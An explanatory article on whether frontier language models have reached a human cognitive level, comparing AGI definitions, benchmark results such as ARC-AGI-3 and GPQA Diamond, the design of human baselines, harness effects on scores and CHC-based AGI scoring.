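# Have frontier language models reached a human cognitive level, and who is competent to judge?

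## What is being claimed when a model is said to be at a human cognitive level?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text. Once it does this well enough, it can also answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the list changes quickly. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels, treated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as frontier models. The frontier now includes Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI presented Astra as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may have arrived or be close.

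AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Many writers use "human-level AI" to mean the same thing. Most claims that a model has reached this level start from a test score.

### From a question to a score

An object with a mass of 2 kg travels at a steady 3 metres per second. What net force acts on it? Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give this as an example of what a well-educated adult should know. Steady velocity means zero acceleration, and force equals mass times acceleration, so the answer is zero. (The hasty answer, 6, comes from multiplying the two numbers in the question.)

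Before a model takes a test, someone writes down the answers that the grader will treat as correct, which are called the test's ground truth. For a physics question about the net force on an object, the ground truth might be "0". The model receives the question as text and produces text in return, and a scoring rule compares that text with the ground truth. Under the rule called exact match, "0" earns a point and "6" earns nothing. The correct response "no net force acts on it" also earns nothing if the software that reads it is crude. A model that earns 176 points on two hundred such questions scores 88%.

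A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and divided each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match. The claim is whatever researchers then conclude about the model's reasoning.

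A score of 88% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the AI system. Common practice falls far short of this. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with a human baseline. Where a baseline does exist, it often comes from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). The same paper attributes part of the contradictory news about humans and machines to the choice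 of people and tasks. For example, if physics students average 92% on the quiz above and the general public averages 40%, a model that scores 88% is slightly below human level by the first baseline and far above it by the second.

### Which humans?

Morris and colleagues ask which tasks and which people are meant when AGI is popularly described as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. An older survey of AI experts, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), avoided the phrase "human-level" because it was elusive and put respondents off. It asked instead about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

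People mean at least three different things by a "human cognitive level." The least demanding standard is the average adult. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Hendrycks and colleagues set a somewhat higher standard, the well-educated adult, but expressly exclude the combined knowledge of all such adults.

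A stricter standard compares the model with experts in each field, such as physicists in physics and lawyers in law. Morris and colleagues take a similar approach in their levels, ranking a system only against adults who have the relevant skill. A model's English writing, for instance, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" if it reaches at least the 90th. The restriction matters a great deal for specialised work, because most people would score close to zero on a test of organic chemistry, and a model could beat the average adult there while being a poor chemist. However, a good physicist is not usually a good lawyer as well, so a system that met the expert standard in every field would be doing something no single person does.

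The strictest standard is the best person at every task. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". His examples were a new theory of physics on the order of general relativity and a new genre of art like those created by Mozart or Picasso, and he also included physical skill. When Kantrowitz objected that this sounded like superintelligence, Hassabis replied that individual humans have done these things, so the human brain is capable of them. Superintelligence, he said, would do things no brain can, such as think in 14 dimensions. Legg's "full AGI" similarly covers the whole human range, up to new scientific theories and symphonies.

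Hassabis requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs for AGI. Four academics at UC San Diego, who argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here, put such breakthroughs in a "superhuman" tier beyond AGI, according to Erika Johnson of the same university. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is at a human level.

The invented scores below, each out of 100, show how far apart the standards are.

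| Task | Model | Average adult | Typical expert in that task | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School physics questions | 98 | 45 | 90 | 100 |
| Finding the flaw in a contract | 92 | 60 | 85 | 98 |
| Writing a short story | 78 | 40 | 70 | 97 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 60 | 55 | 75 | 95 |

The model beats the average adult on all four tasks but loses to the best person on all four, so it passes the first standard and fails the strictest. Against the experts, it passes if the scores are averaged, 82 to 80, but fails if it must match them on every task, because it trails them by 15 points in learning the game. Because an average can conceal such a gap, Burnell and colleagues want a cognitive profile, with a separate score for each ability, instead of one total. They say a system that falls below the human median in even one of ten mental faculties is likely to struggle in at least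 some real situations.

The right-hand column would also be very hard to fill in with real data. Burnell and colleagues make the 99th percentile their top profile, partly because it is difficult to put error bars on a maximum. They add that no practical sample of people is likely to capture the full extent of what humans can do. A thousand volunteers, for example, will almost certainly not include anyone as able as Einstein. An ordinary human baseline can support claims about average adults and, with careful recruitment, about experts, but it gives little support to claims about the best humans.

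Which tasks a model must perform is a separate question from which people it is compared with. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task, as Musser points out, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could address almost any subject. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes from the breadth of those early models that AGI arrived with them. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is crucial but also require performance. For them, a model that will attempt any mathematics problem but is not reliably right has not reached AGI. Their scheme leaves open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass.

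### Performance and ability

Even when the people and the tasks are fixed, a score of 176 out of 200 measures only a model's performance. Saying that the model "understands school physics" requires inferring an ability from that performance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, and that "superhuman" in this literature often means only that a model beat the average human accuracy on a set of questions.

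The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that a machine with a certain mark on an exam such as the SAT or the bar exam cannot necessarily do what a person with the same mark could do. The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in 2019, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises: benchmarks measure skill, and with enough training data a developer can give a model skill without any general capacity to reason.

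Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues illustrate it with AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator, so its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore gives little idea of how it would do on similar problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle. The physics question has a different weakness, because a model that met the question and its answer in training can produce "0" without understanding force. One check is to have the object gain 3 metres per second every second, which changes the answer to 6 newtons. A model that had only memorised the original would probably get this version wrong.

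Poor construct validity can also hide an ability that a model has. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured output format, so a model may lose marks for its formatting and look weak at reasoning. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A score alone is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, whether it suggests that a model has an ability or lacks it.

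Ability is also distinct from method. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which does as well as ours by any means. A system could have either without the other. Morris and colleagues base their definition only on what a system can do. But method still matters when interpreting test scores. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) warns against assuming that a model and a person with equal scores solved the task in the same way, and recommends comparing their errors and their success on new tasks. People who do well on one test usually do well on the next, but this may not hold for a model that reaches its answers by an unfamiliar method.

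The dispute about cognitive level concerns what a system can do, which is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean either superintelligence or the question of whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Morris and colleagues leave both consciousness and the capacity for feeling out of their definition, and note that scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. A system could match the best person on every row of the table above, and whether it felt anything would still be an open question.

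### Three jobs for an evaluator

Writing the questions, marking the answers and drawing the conclusions are three jobs that need different competence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) distinguishes the annotator, who sets the correct answers in advance, from the evaluator, who assesses what the system produces. In the wider sense, an evaluator is anyone who does any of the three jobs.

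The first step is to set the tasks. Setting the physics quiz requires someone who knows school physics well enough to write down the correct answers and can tell which questions a person might get right from memory alone.

Grading the quiz requires no knowledge of physics, because a few lines of code can compare "6" with "0". But a poem has no answer key, so the grader has to be able to recognise a good one. Carro and colleagues therefore call for a human or AI evaluator wherever the criteria have no mathematical definition and nobody has labelled the right answers beforehand.

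Inferring a cognitive level from the grades is a separate job. It requires asking who was in the human baseline and under what conditions they were tested, whether the questions had leaked into the training data, and what other than the ability being tested could explain the grades. A psychologist who has forgotten all their physics might do this better than a physicist who writes excellent questions. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a person questions an unseen partner by text and guesses whether it is a machine, so the same person writes the questions, judges the answers and draws the conclusion.

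The result of Legg's proposed test for AGI depends partly on who does the testing. A system passes if it can do all the typical human cognitive tasks and if teams of people, given months to search and full access to its workings, can't find a weak point. If they find none, the system may have no weak points, or the teams may not have been good enough at setting tasks that would reveal them.

### Two questions

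People often argue two disputes as one. The first is whether the scores of frontier models show cognition at a level comparable to humans'. The second is who is competent to judge this, and in particular whether an evaluator must be more capable than the thing it evaluates.

Even if a model were at expert level in every field, a given person might not be able to establish this, since a lawyer, for example, cannot check its physics. Agreeing on a competent panel would settle who should examine the evidence, but not what they would find. If no competent judge exists, the model's level is unknown, which is no reason to think it high or low.

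The two disputes are connected because the choice of standard affects who is competent to judge. If "human-level" means the average adult, many people can write the questions and check the answers. If it means the best person at every task, someone has to recognise a new theory of physics as correct and important when perhaps nobody alive could have produced it.

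## How do frontier models compare with people on the best-known benchmarks?

Machine-learning researchers usually treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline, as Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. Five benchmarks are often cited in arguments about human-level AI, but two of them, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath Tier 4, were released without a human score. On ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA Diamond, models now score well above the average person who took the same test. On ARC-AGI-3, the result depends on the software around the model.

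### ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that nobody should be able to prepare for them, and they require no language or schooling. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, this means cropping the picture to a framed area, enlarging the coloured shapes and placing each one in the hole it fits.

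OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, the highest score in *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs these tests. Eighteen months earlier, the best models scored 3%.

The human figures come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which tested 407 people from a wide range of occupations. Participants worked individually at computers in a conference room. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each grid they attempted.

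The same study supports four different figures for human performance. People succeeded in 62% of all 13,405 attempts, including attempts at puzzles that the researchers later dropped. On the puzzles kept in the benchmark, they succeeded in 66% of attempts, or 75% when the results are grouped by puzzle. At least two participants solved each of the final puzzles, so by that measure the human score is 100%.

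The pooled group scored 100% because the researchers removed any puzzle that fewer than two people could solve. Any single participant did not necessarily come close to that score. The lower figures, which average over attempts, probably underestimate slightly what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who glanced at a hard one and moved on to earn $5 elsewhere was recorded as having failed. GPT-6.2 scores some 20 to 30 points above the average attempt and about 4 points below the pooled group.

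Unlike the human participants, the models may also have seen this kind of puzzle before. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while working on a puzzle, although its instructions didn't include that code. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. The model would then be very familiar with the type of puzzle, even if each test puzzle was new to it. Even a tiny model can solve some ARC puzzles by specialising. *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) report for the news site Paktechstan, mentions a model with 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that was trained from scratch and scored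 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which a player can discover only by moving around. The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

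Finishing is not enough for a high score, because the benchmark also rewards finishing in few moves. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. Suppose the human figure is 10 actions. A model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight than early ones, and a level that the model never completes scores zero. A total of 63% could therefore come from a model that finishes everything with about 26% more moves than people need, or from one that plays very efficiently and gets stuck on the last level of many games.

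ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. They attended 90-minute sessions and had one try at each game. Base pay was about $130 (a later ARC Prize post gives $115), plus $5 for each game they completed. The organisers didn't mention AI or ARC Prize to them. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

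ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this is true of the testers as a group but misleading about how individual testers did. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of the twelve who tried sp80 did. The published counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 plays, or 42%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the game logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% under the benchmark's own scoring rule. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate fits well with the completion counts.

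ARC Prize sets the 100% mark for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. On the last level of sp80, that group is only two people. A model that scores 100% therefore matches the median person among those who succeeded, which is a good deal harder than matching the median person among everyone who tried.

ARC Prize originally set an even higher bar, the second-best player on each level. It moved to the median because one lucky early choice in a game could give a player an unbeatable count. The change was sensible and raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time, but a perfect score now means playing as well as an ordinary successful player rather than about as well as the best person in a group of ten.

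### Two scores for one model

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private set of 55 games. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes the model's moves back, and controls how much of its own history the model can see.

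A model like Astra produces lengthy private reasoning before it makes a move. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, discards that reasoning after each move. The model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible reply. Astra became very good at writing these notes. One read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Astra had to work out again anything it left out of its notes.

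The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long conversation. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and when the record grows too long, it uses compaction, which replaces the record with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with extra reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored under the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum.

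OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. By September it had decided to publish both kinds of result.

For comparing a model with people, the score with the adapter is more suitable, because the adapter gives the model something closer to the memory people already have. A person who works out on move 12 that the red block opens the door still knows it on move 40, and the people tested in San Francisco didn't have to write it down first. Under the Standard harness, the model is more like a player who loses her train of thought after every move and has to rely on a notepad. The Standard harness is better for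 comparing Astra with a Google model, because both then play under the same conditions.

The adapter isn't a perfect match for human memory either. A stored record of past reasoning may be more exact than anything a person can hold in mind for an hour, and the human testers had no scratchpad. ARC Prize also can't inspect the preserved reasoning. But the adapter is a general feature of OpenAI's product, unlike a harness built around the games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a variant of one game, but still scored 0.0% with the same harness on another game. Most of the intelligence behind the 97.1% may have come from the people who wrote the harness.

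Astra seems to beat the average tester with either harness, but it matches the people who finished only when it uses the adapter. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. With the Standard harness it scored 62.7%, which is well below that person but above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. That estimate is for the public games. The private games are harder for both people and machines, so the average person would probably score lower on them.

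Astra compares less favorably with people on cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Many reports mixed up results from different harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as if one model generation had brought a gain of 92 points. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The news site TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake in its launch coverage.

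Later results still show a gap between scores with an adapter and scores on the Standard harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter in November and 70.3% on the Standard harness, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Standard results at 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% on the Standard harness. With adapters, these models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can barely distinguish between them. ARC Prize is working on a successor for early 2027, meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

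### Three tests of expert knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam, unlike the ARC tests, consists almost entirely of questions that require specialised knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published it in 2025. About a thousand specialists contributed its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers kept a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, so low scores at launch were guaranteed. GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% when it can use tools, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

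The exam came out without a human baseline, and a useful one is hard to define. It has 2,500 questions across a hundred subjects, or about 25 per subject. An ornithologist who answered every question about birds and no others would score around 1%. The thousand people who wrote the questions would together score close to 100%, missing only those where the official answer is wrong. A score of 57.2% is therefore almost certainly far above what any individual would get and well below what the specialists would get as a group. The score doesn't show whether the model is better than an ornithologist at questions about birds, which is what the expert standard requires.

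GPQA Diamond has better human data. Its 198 multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level. A chemistry question might describe a series of reactions and ask which of four compounds is the final product. The questions come from the larger GPQA collection, published in 2023 by David Rein and colleagues, who hired specialists through a freelancing site to write questions and answer one another's, with bonuses for correct answers. On the larger collection, specialists in the right field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

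The Diamond questions are mostly those that the specialists got right and the outsiders got wrong. This selection makes for good questions, but it also makes the original specialists' scores too high to serve as a baseline, because their correct answers helped decide which questions were included. OpenAI later recruited a separate group of people with doctorates, who scored 69.7%. Models passed that score in 2024, and by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. This is the models' clearest win over experts in this group of benchmarks, on a multiple-choice test that covers three sciences.

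FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. It launched in 2025 with 50 problems, which professional mathematicians wrote to resemble research. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, such as a very large whole number, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the set is small, each problem is worth about two percentage points.

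Tier 4 also came out without a human baseline. The closest substitute is a contest that Epoch held in 2025 on easier FrontierMath problems. Eight teams, made up of about forty strong mathematics students and specialists, had internet access and four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Neither number is much use as a baseline for Tier 4, where the problems are harder and a mathematician might reasonably want weeks. A fair comparison would give people that time, and its designers would have to decide whether to mark down a number theorist for failing at geometry.

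| Benchmark | Model score | Human figure | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) | 66% of attempts; at least two people solved every puzzle | 407 people, paid, in 90-minute sessions |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 100% = median successful player; average tester about 48% on public games | 458 members of the public, paid, about ten per game |
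| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, reported December 2026) | As above | As above |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% with tools (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | None | None |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | 69.7% | People with doctorates, recruited by OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | None | None |

Each row gives one number for one kind of task, which is a long way from the cognitive profile that Burnell and colleagues want.

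### What a human baseline should report

The human columns are patchy, which is typical of the field. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable claims about differences between people and models, including the common claim that a model is "superhuman". They turned their recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline into a checklist that researchers can use before testing anyone.

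A separate standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers the reporting of tests for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, but most of its guidance on human baselines applies to other subjects too. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They should also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and what they used instead.

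ARC-AGI-3 does well by this standard. ARC Prize reports the number of people tested, their pay, the location and the rules, and it has released step-by-step recordings of the public games. The hardest requirement is to list the differences between the human and model tests. The model receives each screen as text, while people see a picture. The ARC-AGI-3 paper also describes stopping a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, whereas people were limited mainly by time. The model also may or may not keep its reasoning between moves, and this alone made a 37-point difference to Astra's score in September.

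STREAM also calls for a short justification when the summary of human performance is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model. This would have prevented much confusion over ARC. "Humans score 100%" and "humans score 48%" are both defensible descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 testers, and a reader who sees only one will draw the wrong conclusion about Astra's performance.

### Thirty people or a thousand

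Even a carefully described baseline can rest on too few people. Suppose researchers pick adults at random, give each of them one puzzle drawn at random from a large pool, and find that 60% solve it. Another group of adults would have produced a slightly different percentage. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such studies. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* people, it runs roughly from

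*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)  to  *p* + 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 18 of 30 people succeed, the square root is 0.089 and the interval runs from 42% to 78%. If 600 of 1,000 people succeed, the square root is 0.015 and the interval runs from 57% to 63%.

Suppose a model scores 70% on puzzles from the same pool. Comparing it with the baseline of 30 people shows very little, because the true human rate could easily be 50%, which would put the model far ahead, or 75%, which would put it behind. Against the baseline of 1,000, the model looks clearly better than the average adult, since 70% is well above the top of the interval.

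But the model's score is uncertain as well. If the model solved 70 puzzles out of 100, its interval runs from 61% to 79%. Its lead over the thousand people is then 10 points, give or take about 9.5, which is only just distinguishable from no lead. If it solved 700 out of 1,000, the lead is 10 points, give or take about 4. To show that a model beats people, researchers therefore need many people and many questions.

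In real baselines, each person usually attempts many puzzles. If 30 people try 20 puzzles each, their 600 attempts carry less information than one attempt each by 600 people would, because one unusually able participant can add 20 successes. Chollet and colleagues found that their participants varied a lot in speed and accuracy. Putting their 13,405 attempts into the formula would give an interval of less than one point on either side of 62%, which is too narrow for a study of 407 people.

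Very few people played each ARC-AGI-3 game. Two of twelve finished sp80, for example, and a confidence interval suited to small samples puts the true share of people who could finish it between about 5% and 45%. Averaging over many games reduces this uncertainty considerably, but it can't correct for bias in who took part. If the people who answer an advertisement in San Francisco are better at puzzles than other adults, recruiting ten times as many of them would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too high for adults in general.

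## What do tests modelled on human intelligence testing show?

For more than a century, psychologists have compared individuals with large, carefully chosen samples of other people. Most AI benchmarks lack such a comparison, so some researchers have given language models adult IQ tests, and others have built new tests on the theory behind IQ tests.

### A map of human abilities

If a thousand people take four tests, on vocabulary, general knowledge, jigsaw-like puzzles and rotating shapes in the head, those who do well on one will tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. But vocabulary scores will predict general knowledge better than they predict shape rotation. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a smaller number of underlying abilities that could explain correlations like these. Here it would probably find a verbal ability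 behind the first two tests, a spatial ability behind the other two, and something general behind all four.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, grew out of decades of such analyses. It places general intelligence, or *g*, at the top of three levels. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes. Nearly all major IQ tests of the past three decades follow this model, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025).

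Factor analysis works on the differences between people, so it reveals little about anything that nearly every adult can do equally well. A machine might lack such an ability, and someone designing a test to rank adults would have no particular reason to check for it.

### An AGI score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult. They use the CHC model to score AI systems against this definition, dividing cognition into ten domains worth ten points each.

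| Domain | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has after she buys several bags of them | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
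| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat shape that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
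| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The framework divides each domain's ten points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, finding a hidden rule from examples earns up to four points, while planning a trip around a list of constraints earns one. In memory retrieval, four points depend on not making things up. One sample question asks for the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in South Africa, a campaign that never happened. Neither model earned any of those four points.

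The framework describes each task and gives examples, and anyone can try the tasks on a model and award the points by hand. It has no fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, but two graders could reach different totals for the same model.

GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that the model has 57% of a person's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the 100% mark as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, so many real graduates would presumably fall short of it. They did not derive the mark from a sample of people. A model also gets no credit for going beyond that level, so one that knows far more history than any graduate earns the same two points for history as one that knows just enough.

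The equal weights also make hearing worth as much as mathematics, so a low total can reflect missing senses as well as poor thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. Of the 73 points that GPT-4 missed, 28 were for sight, hearing and the parts of working memory that rely on them. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and had a degree from Radcliffe College, would have lost roughly a quarter of the points for similar reasons.

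These scores are also getting old. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published score for a 2026 model. Models have improved a lot at visual tasks since GPT-5, so a current model would probably score above 57%.

### The missing memory

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. The test items are things people do without noticing, such as summarising the end of a novel draft they read yesterday or formatting a balance sheet the way a colleague explained earlier in the week.

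A language model's general knowledge is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed in ordinary use. The model can refer to something the user wrote an hour ago if it is still part of the input, but a new conversation normally starts without it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

Developers work around the problem by giving models very long inputs, such as a whole set of company documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strong ability to make up for a missing one. They argue that it is expensive and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer something like an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience. OpenAI's compaction feature, which greatly helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, is presumably also a contortion, since it summarises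 a long record without changing what the model has learned.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

Imagine a model that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage. The usual way to combine the ten scores is the arithmetic mean, which adds them and divides by ten:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

(100 × 100 × … × 100 × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

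By the first method the model is nearly at AGI, and by the second it has made no progress at all.

Using an arithmetic mean assumes that abilities can substitute for one another, so ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten lost points in memory. Using a geometric mean assumes that every ability is indispensable, so a zero in any one of them makes the overall score zero. Fourati argues for a measure closer to the second assumption because human abilities depend on each other. Reasoning, for instance, needs working memory to hold the steps.

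Neither assumption fits people with severe memory loss very well. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on an IQ test and could hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he needed care for the rest of his life. His abilities were far below what a score of 90% would suggest, but clearly above zero.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If the imaginary model's memory score rises from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%, while its arithmetic mean rises from 90% to 90.1%. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which should be 0% because GPT-5 scored zero for memory. Fourati replaced that zero with a tiny positive number to keep the mean from being zero, and the result depends on the number chosen. With GPT-5's published domain scores, replacing the zero with 1% gives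 39%.

To avoid relying on a single formula, Fourati averages over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to one that penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean does. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to the 58% total that paper gives GPT-5. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and their closeness could easily be a coincidence.

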